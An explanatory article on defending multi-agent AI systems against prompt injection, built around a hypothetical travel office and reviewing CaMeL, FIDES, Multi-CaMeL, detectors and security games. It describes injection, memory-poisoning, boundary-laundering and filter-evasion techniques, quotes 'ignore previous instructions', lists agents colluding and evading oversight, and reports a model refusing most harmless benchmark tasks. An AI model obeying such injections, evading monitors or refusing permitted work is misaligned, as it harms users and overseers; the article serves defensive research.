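# Defending multi-agent AI systems against open-ended attacks

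## Multi-agent systems and attacks that cannot be listed

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that affect one another through messages or a shared environment. An agent is a program that uses a large language model to pursue a task over several steps, acting through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026), a survey, lists trading, appointment scheduling and the defence of computer networks among the uses of such systems. In its definition, each agent also makes its own decisions, may have information the others lack, and may pursue its own aims or those of whoever gave it the task. These agents often communicate in free-form language, whereas older distributed software mostly exchanged messages in fixed formats.

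Free-form language makes the agents flexible, but it also opens them to attack. A database can keep commands and data apart, so a properly written query never runs what a customer types into a form as a command. A language model has no such separation. David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and only ever predicts what comes next. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in data that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. David C warns that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix like the one databases have.

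### A travel office with four agents

In a hypothetical travel office, four agents do the work. A customer asks for three nights in Lisbon at no more than 150 euros a night. The planner breaks the request into steps and assigns them to the other agents. The web reader looks up hotels and reports their prices and a summary of their reviews. The booking agent fills in reservation forms and exchanges messages with hotels. Only the payments agent, which holds the office's card, can spend money.

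Text from strangers enters the system at two points. The web reader takes in everything on the pages it visits, including reviews that anyone can post, and the booking agent reads the hotels' replies. The planner and the payments agent never open a web page, but they act on what the other two report. A sentence in a review can therefore pass from the web reader to the planner and then to the payments agent, which has the card.

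Whether this office is secure depends on who attacks it. A threat model describes what the attacker can see, change and control, and what the defender wants to protect. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes attackers by their position (an outsider, a legitimate user or a supplier of components), their knowledge of the system, their goal and their persistence. Their knowledge ranges from "black-box", where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, to "white-box", where the attacker has the model itself. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), research has moved from white-box attacks on bare models towards black-box attacks on working agents, which is the more practical setting.

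Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gives a threat model that fits the travel office with little change. The attacker controls part of a tool's output, such as a review on a booking site, but cannot alter the user's request, the agent, or the program that screens the agent's inputs. The office's version would also list what needs protecting: the money on the card, the customer's personal details, and the service itself.

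Most defences also rest on trust assumptions, which are conditions a defence needs but does not itself enforce, such as the planner being honest. Chu counts six classes of actor that a designer might assume are honest: the developer, the operator, the user, other agents, suppliers of components, and the environment, which deserves the least trust. Many agents nevertheless treat whatever a tool returns as authoritative. Chu traces every attack on tool use in a survey of 116 papers to this mistake, though a single person did the classifying.

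### Why nobody can write the list

An open-ended attack comes from a set that the defender cannot list in advance, such as the texts that the web reader might meet. A vocabulary of ten thousand words allows 10^80 sequences of twenty words. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many to write down that a model would read as a request to pay somebody. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" does little because, as David C notes, an attacker can rephrase without end.

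An attacker can rephrase an injection so that it contains no instruction. Suppose a hotel writes to the booking agent that the customer agreed by telephone to a flexible rate at 40 euros more. The message contains only a claim, which might be true. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) uses cases of this kind to dispute the usual picture of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data, and supports the point with a short proof. Suppose the claim is true in one situation and invented by an attacker in another, and the two look identical to the agent after every check it can make. The agent must then act on the claim with the same probability p in both, so it falls for the lie with probability p and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates always add up to one, so a stricter or laxer policy can only lower one by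 raising the other.

The proof does not show that such pairs exist in every deployment. The office could distinguish the two situations by telephoning the customer or by accepting only agreements that carry the customer's digital signature. But each check can verify only some claims, and the attacker can invent new ones.

Attackers also learn from failure. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to fit it, and the change can be small. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes attacks that plant text in an agent's long-term memory. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injection, it flagged 85% of the planted texts worded as directives and 6% of those worded as descriptions. ChatGPT seems to have been reacting to the commanding tone. A purpose-built filter flagged none of the planted texts.

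In a multi-agent system, the text that causes harm may have been written by one of the system's own agents. For example, suppose a web-reading agent summarizes forty reviews, one of them planted by an attacker. A planning agent turns the summary into an order and sends it to a payments agent. The order no longer contains the attacker's wording, but it may still have the effect the attacker intended. A defender trying to list every attack would need to include every hostile review and every summary and order that could result from one.

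The possible consequences are just as varied. An attacker who compromises an agent controls its behaviour, wholly or in part, and the agent can do anything its tools allow. According to David C, an injection is at worst equivalent to giving the attacker those tools directly. An attacker could make the web reader return false reports and perhaps run some odd searches, but could use the payments agent to spend money on the card.

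A detector trained on many known attacks can still miss others. Liu tested fifteen such detectors, setting each to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless texts. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and coding questions, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates agents doing office, travel and banking tasks. PIGuard's training data had included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. It had also included 53 of the 62 attack sentences in a third collection, though only as short prompts. When Liu placed the sentences from that collection inside the records that tools return, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones in its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on a sentence did not help PIGuard detect it in this new context.

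Horizon-Labs, the best detector on agent tasks, did far better. Its training data resembled what agents read, and it caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in a customer-service benchmark, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA. Detectors can be useful when traffic resembles their training data, but attackers have an incentive to make it look different.

Filters that screen prompts before they reach a model also have a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no filter much faster than the model it protects can work for every model, assuming that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. These puzzles are cryptographic constructions that anyone can produce quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle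 and disguises the result as an ordinary prompt. A model with enough computing time opens the puzzle and obeys, but a much faster filter cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem still allows a good filter for a particular model, but anyone selling one needs to argue why it works for that model.

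### Three kinds of security claim

"Secure" can mean three different things in this literature, and treating them as one causes much confusion. For a given defence, let L(a) be the probability that an attack a succeeds, and let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits.

A bounded guarantee states that L(a) stays below some figure for every a in A. It requires no list of attacks because it limits what the attacker can do, whatever text the attacker writes. Suppose that ordinary code in the travel office copies the payee and the amount from an order the customer has confirmed, and that no agent can write to either field. Then no review can redirect the payment, and we can know this without reading the reviews. The guarantee holds only within its stated limit. It fails if someone breaks into the program that stores the order, and it does not cover a hotel that lies about its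 rooms.

A search result reports the largest L(a) that somebody found by trying hard, with human experts or with automated attackers. A sample average reports the mean of L(a) over a fixed collection of attacks, and papers usually call it the attack success rate. If the search includes the sample, the three quantities stand in a fixed order:

average over the sample ≤ largest value the search found ≤ largest value over A

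The defender cares about the right-hand term, and only a bounded guarantee gives an upper bound on it. A high figure from a search proves that the defence is weak, but a low one may mean either that the defence is strong or that the searchers stopped too early.

Attacks that adapt to a system can succeed far more often than a fixed set of attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how often incoming emails could make an email assistant send a message its user had not authorised. Their fixed set of emails succeeded 0.67% of the time. They then let a second language model rewrite the emails in response to the assistant's behaviour, with three separate attempts of up to fifteen rounds on each of 150 scenarios, and the rate rose to 96.7%. Some of the increase comes from counting a scenario as lost if any one of many tries worked, but that cannot be the main explanation, because the attacking model's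 first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases. The attacking model could also see the assistant's standing instructions. Even so, its best emails worked between 63.3% and 92.6% of the time when sent unchanged to assistants built on three other models, two from OpenAI and one from Google.

Sample averages are also hard to compare. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that studies of defences use different agents, attacks and criteria for success, and concludes that they show a partial reduction in risk. An office that faces careless, recycled attacks benefits from a filter that stops most of them, but it should not raise the limit on its card because of the average.

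### Classes of threat and kinds of attacker

Attacks can still be sorted by type even though nobody can list them all. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues distinguish ten classes of threat that interaction between agents creates or worsens. The table gives an example of each class from the travel office or its surroundings.

| Class | What happens | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and information integrity | Private facts leak, or false ones spread, as agents pass work on | A summary for a hotel includes the customer's passport number |
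| Collusion and exfiltration | Agents hide messages in ordinary-looking text | The booking agent encodes customer data in the wording of routine enquiries |
| Exploitation | An agent uses an advantage in computing power, data or access at others' expense | A partner firm's agent gets the web reader to do its research unpaid |
| Swarm attacks | Many agents pool small contributions | Thousands of agents flood the office with enquiries |
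| Heterogeneous attacks | An attacker splits a harmful task among models that each seem safe | One model builds a fake booking site, another writes the deceptive text |
| Oversight attacks | Agents evade or corrupt whoever supervises them | The booking agent splits a large charge into sums too small for human review |
| Cascade attacks | A local fault spreads from agent to agent | One planted review distorts the summary, the plan and the payment |
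| Conflict and social dilemmas | Agents with partly opposed aims damage a shared resource | Rival offices hold rooms they do not need until none are left |
| Physical and embodied attacks | False sensor data or tampering misleads machines | One driverless taxi's false position corrupts the map its fleet shares |
| Sociotechnical threats | Agents manipulate people and institutions | Several seemingly independent agents praise the same bad hotel |

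Some rows have stronger evidence than others. For heterogeneous attacks, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones and others in which a capable, well-guarded model and a weaker model without safeguards together produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, while either model alone did so in less than 3%. Other rows are forecasts, because the survey aims to describe threats that the structure of these systems permits, including some rarely seen in practice so far. One attack can also fall under several rows, since the planted review could cause both a cascade and a leak. The whole classification is based on the view that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

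The survey also extends the usual description of the attacker. The attacker's position in the agent graph (the map of which agents can message which) determines which agents the attacker can influence. An attacker who controls the web reader must go through the planner to reach the card, while one who controls the planner can instruct all three of the other agents. Reach, which the survey calls influence radius, is how far the effects spread from that position. The source of intent may be a human who ordered the harm, an agent's training, or a mixture in which a human sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. The damage may look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Tighter access rules stop a hostile user but don't fix a badly chosen training reward. When several agents are compromised, the cautious assumption is that they act together as one attacker.

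The survey lists eight further dimensions along which attacks vary: how detectable they are, how local, whether they spread, whether they combine several harmless-looking steps, how long they take, whether anyone can trace them, whether an attacker is present at all, and whether the harm is reversible. Reversibility directly affects design. The office may recover a mistaken payment from the bank, but it cannot take back a passport number it has disclosed, so disclosing the number needs a firmer barrier than making the payment, even if less money is at stake.

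### Five views of defence

Researchers have proposed five main approaches. The first limits what agents can do, so that an agent misled by hostile text still lacks the means to cause serious harm. The second plans for the strongest attacker, choosing the defence that loses least when the attacker has studied it and picked the most damaging attack. The third assumes that some agents will be compromised, and uses redundancy and voting to keep the system's results correct even when those agents send different false messages to different peers. The fourth monitors messages and actions at run time for signs of an attack and cuts off the affected agents before the damage spreads. The fifth, for agents that belong to different owners, uses protocols designed to let each agent verify who sent a message, on whose authority, and what the sender has committed to.

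## The case for limiting what agents can do, whatever they are told

The travel office's web reader cannot spend money, whatever it reads in a review, because it has no card. Confining agents applies the same reasoning to the whole system. The designer decides beforehand which actions the agents may take and where data may go, and ordinary software enforces these limits. They can provide a bounded guarantee because, unlike a filter, they do not depend on recognising hostile text.

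People who argue for limiting what agents can do assume that attackers will sometimes fool the language model. Microsoft, like David C, advises designers to expect that an injection can make an agent do anything it could do for its user, and adds that the model's own mistakes can have the same effect. The security firm Trail of Bits, in its guide to building such systems, *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, advises treating every agent as potentially compromised and putting the controls in the software that connects the agents. An agent cannot reliably police itself, because an attacker who manipulates it can also make it report that all is well.

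### Limits on tools, plans and data

Least privilege means giving each agent only the tools and data its job requires. In the travel office, the web reader can fetch pages but cannot send anything, and the payments agent's card might allow a single payment of up to 450 euros, the spending limit for three nights in Lisbon. This takes little effort and is worth doing everywhere, but an agent's job may require the tool an attacker wants. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandboxed agent that is allowed to send email. An injection can still make it leak data in a plausible message. The booking agent has to write to hotels, so least privilege alone cannot stop it from sharing too much information with them.

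Under plan-then-execute, the planner lists every step (search, compare, ask the customer to confirm, book, pay) before any agent opens a web page. A hotel review cannot add a step that emails the customer list to a stranger, because the plan is finished before any agent reads the review. The review can still influence which hotel the agents pick.

Information-flow control follows the data. Each piece of data carries a label that records how far to trust it and who may read it, and software works out the label of anything derived from it. For trust, the simplest scheme has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and a text that mixes the two is untrusted. For secrecy, the label can be a set of permitted readers, and combining two pieces of data leaves only the readers they share. If the office and the bank may read the card number, and the office and the hotel may read the passport number, then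 only the office may read a note containing both:

{office, bank} ∩ {office, hotel} = {office}

Software then checks the labels before each tool call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to act and all the inputs to the action are trusted. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. This second policy limits what an injection can make the agent disclose, though the injection can still influence the message.

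A plan-then-execute system may or may not have control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term from the security of ordinary programs, where it means that a program follows only the paths its policy permits. For agents, the paper defines a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools the system calls and in what order, given the values that earlier calls return. An agent or multi-agent system has control-flow integrity if it always stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information.

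In symbols, let u be the trusted information, d the untrusted data and P(u) the plan. The system's behaviour is then

run(P(u), d)

The untrusted data d can affect which branch of the plan the system follows and what values pass through it. It cannot affect P.

### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL combines a fixed plan with labels on data. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023 to separate the model that plans from the model that reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts in detail.

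A privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the data that the tools return. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the Lisbon trip, simplified to one agent with all the office's tools, the plan might look like this:

```
pages = search_hotels("Lisbon", nights=3)
offer = read_with_quarantined_model("Find the best-reviewed hotel "
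                                    "under 150 euros a night", pages)
order = ask_customer_to_confirm(offer)
if order.accepted:
    book(order.hotel)
    pay(order.payee, order.amount)
```

A second, quarantined model reads the reviews. It has no tools, and the program calls it like any other function, passing in text and getting back a structured value, here a hotel and a price. If a review contains an injection, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only return a bad value for `offer`. It cannot add a line to the program or send instructions back to the privileged model.

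The third part is an interpreter, conventional software that runs the program and makes all the tool calls. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and copies those tags to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call, it runs the security policies, which are short Python functions. Each policy takes the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

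The tags are necessary because a fixed plan does not protect the values inside it. Suppose the planner had left out the confirmation step and paid whatever payee the quarantined model found on the page. The steps would run exactly as planned, but the money would go to the attacker. A policy that requires a trusted payee would block this payment, because the payee's tag would show that it came from a web page. In the plan above, the policy could accept the payee because the customer has approved it. This leaves some of the checking to the customer, and Costa and colleagues warn that people asked to confirm too often become inattentive.

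CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they cannot naturally express rules about a whole job. For example, the travel office might want every room that the booking agent reserves to be paid for or released before the job ends. Nikolaou and colleagues add a checker for such rules. It turns the plan into a diagram of all its possible executions and tests each rule against it before the system calls any tool. If a rule fails, the checker gives the planner an execution that breaks it, and the planner can try again. The diagram simplifies loops by allowing any number of repetitions, so the checker will sometimes reject a safe plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that the choice of Python also creates a problem, because features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

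### FIDES: deciding the next step without reading the data

CaMeL's planner writes the whole program before it sees any results. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planner choose each step after the previous one finishes, as ordinary agents do. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) nevertheless places both systems in the Dual LLM family, because both keep untrusted text away from the planner.

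FIDES does this by comparing labels. When a tool returns a result, the software checks whether the result's label is more restrictive than the conversation's current label. If it isn't, the planner sees the result. If it is, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model extract something from it into a new variable, without seeing the contents. The planner can also open the variable, but the conversation then takes on the untrusted label, and the policies forbid consequential actions from that point on.

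Some tasks need a little information from the hidden text. If the customer wants a refundable room, the planner has to know whether the hotel offers refunds. FIDES's design lets the planner request a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model, and software prevents any other output. A policy may then let the planner act on the answer. A dishonest hotel can lie, but one bit only lets it choose between two ways for the planner to proceed, so it cannot insert an instruction. Ten such answers, however, can select among 1,024 combinations, so a cautious policy would also limit how many the planner may request.

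Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, using GPT-4o and one of the benchmark's strongest standard attacks. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent without policies. With its policies switched off, FIDES let through 21, about the same as an agent that discards the tools it does not expect to need (20). With policies on, no injections succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary agent.

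This zero excludes attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successes, three against FIDES and 20 against the ordinary agent with policies. Costa and colleagues inspected these and removed them because the software had blocked the tool call, the policy permitted the action, or the attack changed only the text of an answer. The result therefore means that no attack got past the policies, which is what the design is meant to guarantee, but an attacker who wants something the policies allow would still succeed.

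The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. Designers of real systems have no such list and must decide for themselves which fields a stranger could write to. The researchers also didn't test the enforced yes-or-no answers, which few of the benchmark's tasks needed, so the results don't show how well that part of the design works.

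### What goes wrong when protected agents exchange free text

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the travel office has four. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that running each of them under CaMeL is not enough.

They study systems in which agents form a tree. A parent agent calls its child agents as tools, and each child treats the parent as its user. The travel office has this shape, with the planner at the top. In their demonstration, an orchestrating agent had two children, one that could query a database and one that could send email and Slack messages. All three ran under CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both the planning and the reading model and no security policies beyond the fixed plan. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

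The database agent and the orchestrator behaved as they would have without the attack, since the injection never reached their planning models. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into the instruction it sent to the messaging agent. The messaging agent received this instruction as its user's request, so its planning model treated the injection as a trusted order and added an email to its plan. The system as a whole lost control-flow integrity even though each agent kept its own. In what Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering, data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it passes to another.

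They also prove that the problem is general. Take any tree of two or more agents in which some agent X has a tool that returns untrusted text, and assume that the agents are flexible enough to chain any two tools on request. If X has a child, some request will make X call the tool and then write the result into the child's instructions. If X has a parent, some request will make the parent obtain the text from X and then use it in a second instruction to X. In both cases, an agent's plan depends on untrusted text. The theorem does not establish how often users make such requests.

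Running CaMeL in each agent still blocks attacks that need to hijack one particular agent. The researchers repeated an earlier attack that uses public data to trick a database agent into opening a private table, and it failed in all five trials.

Their remedy, Multi-CaMeL, splits communication between agents into two channels. A parent sends its child a message, which the child's planning model reads, and a separate set of variables, which that model does not read. The planner in the travel office might send the booking agent the message "Reserve the hotel in the variable `hotel` for three nights" and put the hotel's name, which came from a web page, in the variable. The booking agent's program fetches the name only when it runs.

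The interpreter rejects any call whose message depends on a tool's output, because the protocol would be worthless if it relied on the parent's good behaviour. It also keeps the tags on variables as they pass from agent to agent, so that policies about sources and readers can apply across the whole system.

The argument that this restores control-flow integrity starts with the top agent and moves down the tree. The top agent's plan depends only on the user's request. The messages in that plan contain no tool outputs, so each child's plan also depends only on trusted information. Replacing each call to a child with that child's plan, at every level, produces one large plan that no untrusted text has influenced.

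To test the construction, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools in AgentDojo among specialised agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks against each of five models in three configurations: without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent separately, and with Multi-CaMeL. They measured completed tasks in separate runs without attacks.

| Model | Attacks succeeding, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
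|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Running CaMeL in each agent removed nearly all the successful attacks. About nine remained out of 4,745, all cases of boundary laundering, and Multi-CaMeL stopped those too. The attacks were fixed in advance and nobody adapted them to the defence, so these percentages are only averages over that sample. The argument about plans is stronger evidence for Multi-CaMeL, and the experiment checks that the software does roughly what the argument requires.

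The argument does not cover systems whose agents write to a shared memory or pass messages in a cycle as equals, because these systems have no single root from which to pass trust down. Trail of Bits advises designers to avoid cycles anyway, because they let one agent's side effects return as another's input. The travel office can avoid cycles among its own agents, but its booking agent also exchanges messages with hotels' agents, and no interpreter run by the office controls what those agents send.

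### ControlValve: a map of permitted hand-overs

ControlValve, which Jha, Triedman and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies control-flow integrity to the hand-overs between agents. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the system first compares each step with a graph of permitted transitions, and a language model then judges whether the step obeys the rules attached to that transition.

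In the travel office, the graph might allow the planner to call the payments agent only after the customer has confirmed. An injection that makes the web reader call the payments agent directly would then fail, whatever its wording. But the graph cannot block incorrect payments without also blocking correct ones, because both follow the same path. Catching incorrect payments requires rules, such as "pay only the hotel in the confirmed order", and a model that applies them.

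ControlValve's graph can provide a bounded guarantee about the order of steps. Its natural-language rules are weak if the person or system that generated them made them too loose, and they are judged by a language model that an attacker may be able to mislead. Multi-CaMeL and FIDES avoid such a judge by having software compare tags and labels. This provides more certainty than ControlValve's rules but takes more work to design, because someone must supply the labels and write the policies as code.

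### What an attacker can still do inside the limits

Guaranteeing that a plan won't change does not stop false values from flowing through it. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the agent summarises some emails and sends the summary to a colleague, but one of the emails contains an instruction to leave the summary empty. The system makes the right calls in the right order and delivers a blank message. In the travel office, a planted review could send a customer to a filthy hotel without adding a step to the plan. A stricter policy could require every value to be trusted, but then the office could not use reviews.

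An attacker can also influence which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. If the plan is to try a second hotel when the first is full, a false "fully booked" notice on the first hotel's page will send the customer to the second. A stronger property, noninterference, would prevent this by requiring that changes to untrusted data not affect the system's visible behavior. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for practical agents. FIDES instead enforces explicit secrecy, which prevents secret data from being copied directly to places where an outsider can see it. An outsider who watches which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the secret. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

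Policies can be wrong or fail to express what the user meant. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, which a stranger could have written, and showed the planner the dates and amounts. The planner judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The policies allowed the change because every input to the decision was trusted. No attacker was involved. Planning models make mistakes even on data no one has tampered with, and limits on data flows don't prevent mistakes made within those limits.

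Multi-CaMeL also inherits a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which Garby and colleagues identified and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a plan sets the deposit to zero and raises it to 50 euros if the hotel's page lists a required deposit. If the page lists none, the deposit stays at zero, and the interpreter may tag that value as trusted even though it depended on the page. Such an error could let untrusted information into the trusted channel. The proof assumes an interpreter that tracks these dependencies correctly, so it covers the protocol but not necessarily the current code.

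All these systems also depend on some parts being trustworthy. FIDES assumes that the user's messages, the model and the tool descriptions are, and CaMeL assumes the same of the user and the outputs of some tools. If an attacker can rewrite a tool's description, the planner will treat the attacker's words as trusted and may build them into the plan.

### What confinement costs

Measurements suggest that restricting agents makes them less useful, a milder version of the usual objection that a fully restricted agent is safe but useless. Costa and colleagues report that agents built on GPT-4o completed the following percentages of tasks when nobody was attacking them.

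| Configuration | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, policies on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policies on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies. Costa and colleagues emphasise this comparison, which shows that hiding data in variables is better than letting it contaminate the whole conversation. But a company that now runs an unprotected agent would compare the first row with the last, where the average falls from about 84% to 50%. The most encouraging figure, a loss of only 6.3% with OpenAI's o1 model, comes from runs with the policies switched off. With the policies on, using o1 widened FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent to 16 points.

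The travel column is an exception, since the policies don't reduce the ordinary agent's performance there. This is partly because they protect less, letting many travel tools act on untrusted input as long as no confidential data leaks.

Much of the loss comes from tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads. "Pay the bill in this file" is easy to plan, but no one can plan "do what this letter asks" before reading the letter, and that is also the request an attacker hopes for. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of the office tasks in AgentDojo as data-dependent in this sense, 10% of the travel tasks, and over 40% of the banking and chat tasks. They found that most of FIDES's failures were intended, because the policy stopped the agent from moving money after it had read an untrusted file. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names, which a better model would do less often.

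Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested Multi-CaMeL on a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialised agents answer questions about industrial equipment. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points across the five models, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by only 8 points in total. The researchers conclude that the loss is modest for the strongest models and tends to shrink as models improve.

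This is true of some of their results but too generous to others. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on AssetOpsBench without protection, 88.4%, but fell to 67.9% with it. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 lost about 21 points, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost over a third of the tasks they could still do with CaMeL in each agent. Fable 5's results there are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security benchmark. On the other 45, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

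Many of the failures in both benchmarks happened because the agent had committed to a plan with no branch for an unexpected tool output. Sometimes a child agent that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for different ones, and the parent's program continued as normal. Designers can reduce such failures by documenting what each tool returns. The researchers had to do this for every tool, because a planning model cannot write code to handle an output whose format it does not know.

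The way agents are connected also affects how much usefulness is lost to restrictions. Under information-flow control, each agent that handles sensitive data takes on its label, and soon most of the system is restricted, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this in networks of agents without using language models. As a proxy for lost usefulness, they used the share of tool calls that introduce sensitive data or run under a sensitive label. They tested five working agents on a task of twenty tool calls, four of them sensitive. A star layout, in which a central agent passes on everything, raised this share by about 5 percentage points over an ideal layout. A ring raised it by about 3 points, and a network in which every agent could talk directly to every other did not raise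 it.

The travel office has a star layout, so Gregory and colleagues' results suggest letting its agents exchange data directly. But that creates more connections to monitor, and in a fully connected network their number grows with the square of the number of agents. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also helped. No layout eliminated the loss, and the researchers conclude that designers need safe ways to remove labels. The simulation is probably too pessimistic about systems like Multi-CaMeL, because the simulated agents take on the label of anything they forward, whereas a planning model that handles only variable names does not take on the labels of the data.

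Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on which evidence one trusts. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without it, so adding it to that model brought a loss of 21 points and no measured gain in security. On these averages alone, a designer would leave CaMeL out. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak, and that participants in a large public competition found successful injections against every leading model tested. A designer can also apply the guarantee to only part of the system. The travel office could let the web reader browse freely and enforce a strict plan only from the customer's confirmation to the payment, where the right steps seldom depend on anything a stranger has written.

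## The case for planning against the strongest attacker: security games

An office that enforces strict limits on only part of its work has to choose which part, and attackers will look for the parts without them. Security games are mathematical models of this choice. In these models, the measure of a defence is how well it holds up against the attacker's best response, the attack that does the most damage against that defence.

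### A game with two channels

Suppose the travel office employs someone to read incoming text for signs of manipulation, and she has time to check only one of two channels on each job. She catches every attack on the channel she checks and none on the other. In hundreds of euros, a successful attack costs 10 through a web page and 4 through a hotel's message. The attacker gets one attempt per job, so the office's losses are as follows.

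| | Attack on web pages | Attack on hotel messages |
|---|---|---|
| Office checks web pages | 0 | 4 |
| Office checks hotel messages | 10 | 0 |

If she always checks the web pages, an attacker who notices will use the hotel messages, and the office loses 4. Tossing a fair coin is worse, because an attack through the web pages then succeeds half the time, for an expected loss of 5. But suppose she checks the web pages with probability p. The office expects to lose 10(1 − p) if the attacker uses the web pages and 4p if the attacker uses the hotel messages. Raising p lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

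10(1 − p) = 4p, so p = 10/14

The expected loss is then 40/14, or about 2.86, whichever channel the attacker picks.

This is the office's minimax strategy, the one with the smallest worst-case loss. If C(d, a) is the expected loss when the defender plays d and the attacker plays a, a minimax strategy solves

min over d of (max over a of C(d, a))

where d may be a random mixture of actions, as it is here.

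Averaging over test attacks would reverse the ranking of the two schedules. With one test attack on each channel, always checking the web pages gives an average loss of 2, and the minimax strategy gives 2.86. The predictable schedule looks better only because half the test attacks hit the channel it guards, and an informed attacker would avoid that channel.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In this game's equilibrium, the attacker uses the web pages with probability 4/14 and the hotel messages with probability 10/14. The attacker mostly uses the less valuable channel because the office usually checks the other one. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side loses the other gains. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in such games the smallest worst-case loss the defender can guarantee equals the largest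 gain the attacker can guarantee.

### Why the defender moves first

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other responds after seeing it. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) recommends this model for cases where a defender deploys a configuration before the attacker acts. Most software defences fit that description, since attackers can probe a system for as long as it is running.

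The attacker in this model sees the probabilities but not the individual draw. If hotel replies took longer on the days when the office was checking them, an attacker could work out which channel was unchecked, and randomising would no longer help. The office's best option would then be to always check the web pages and lose 4.

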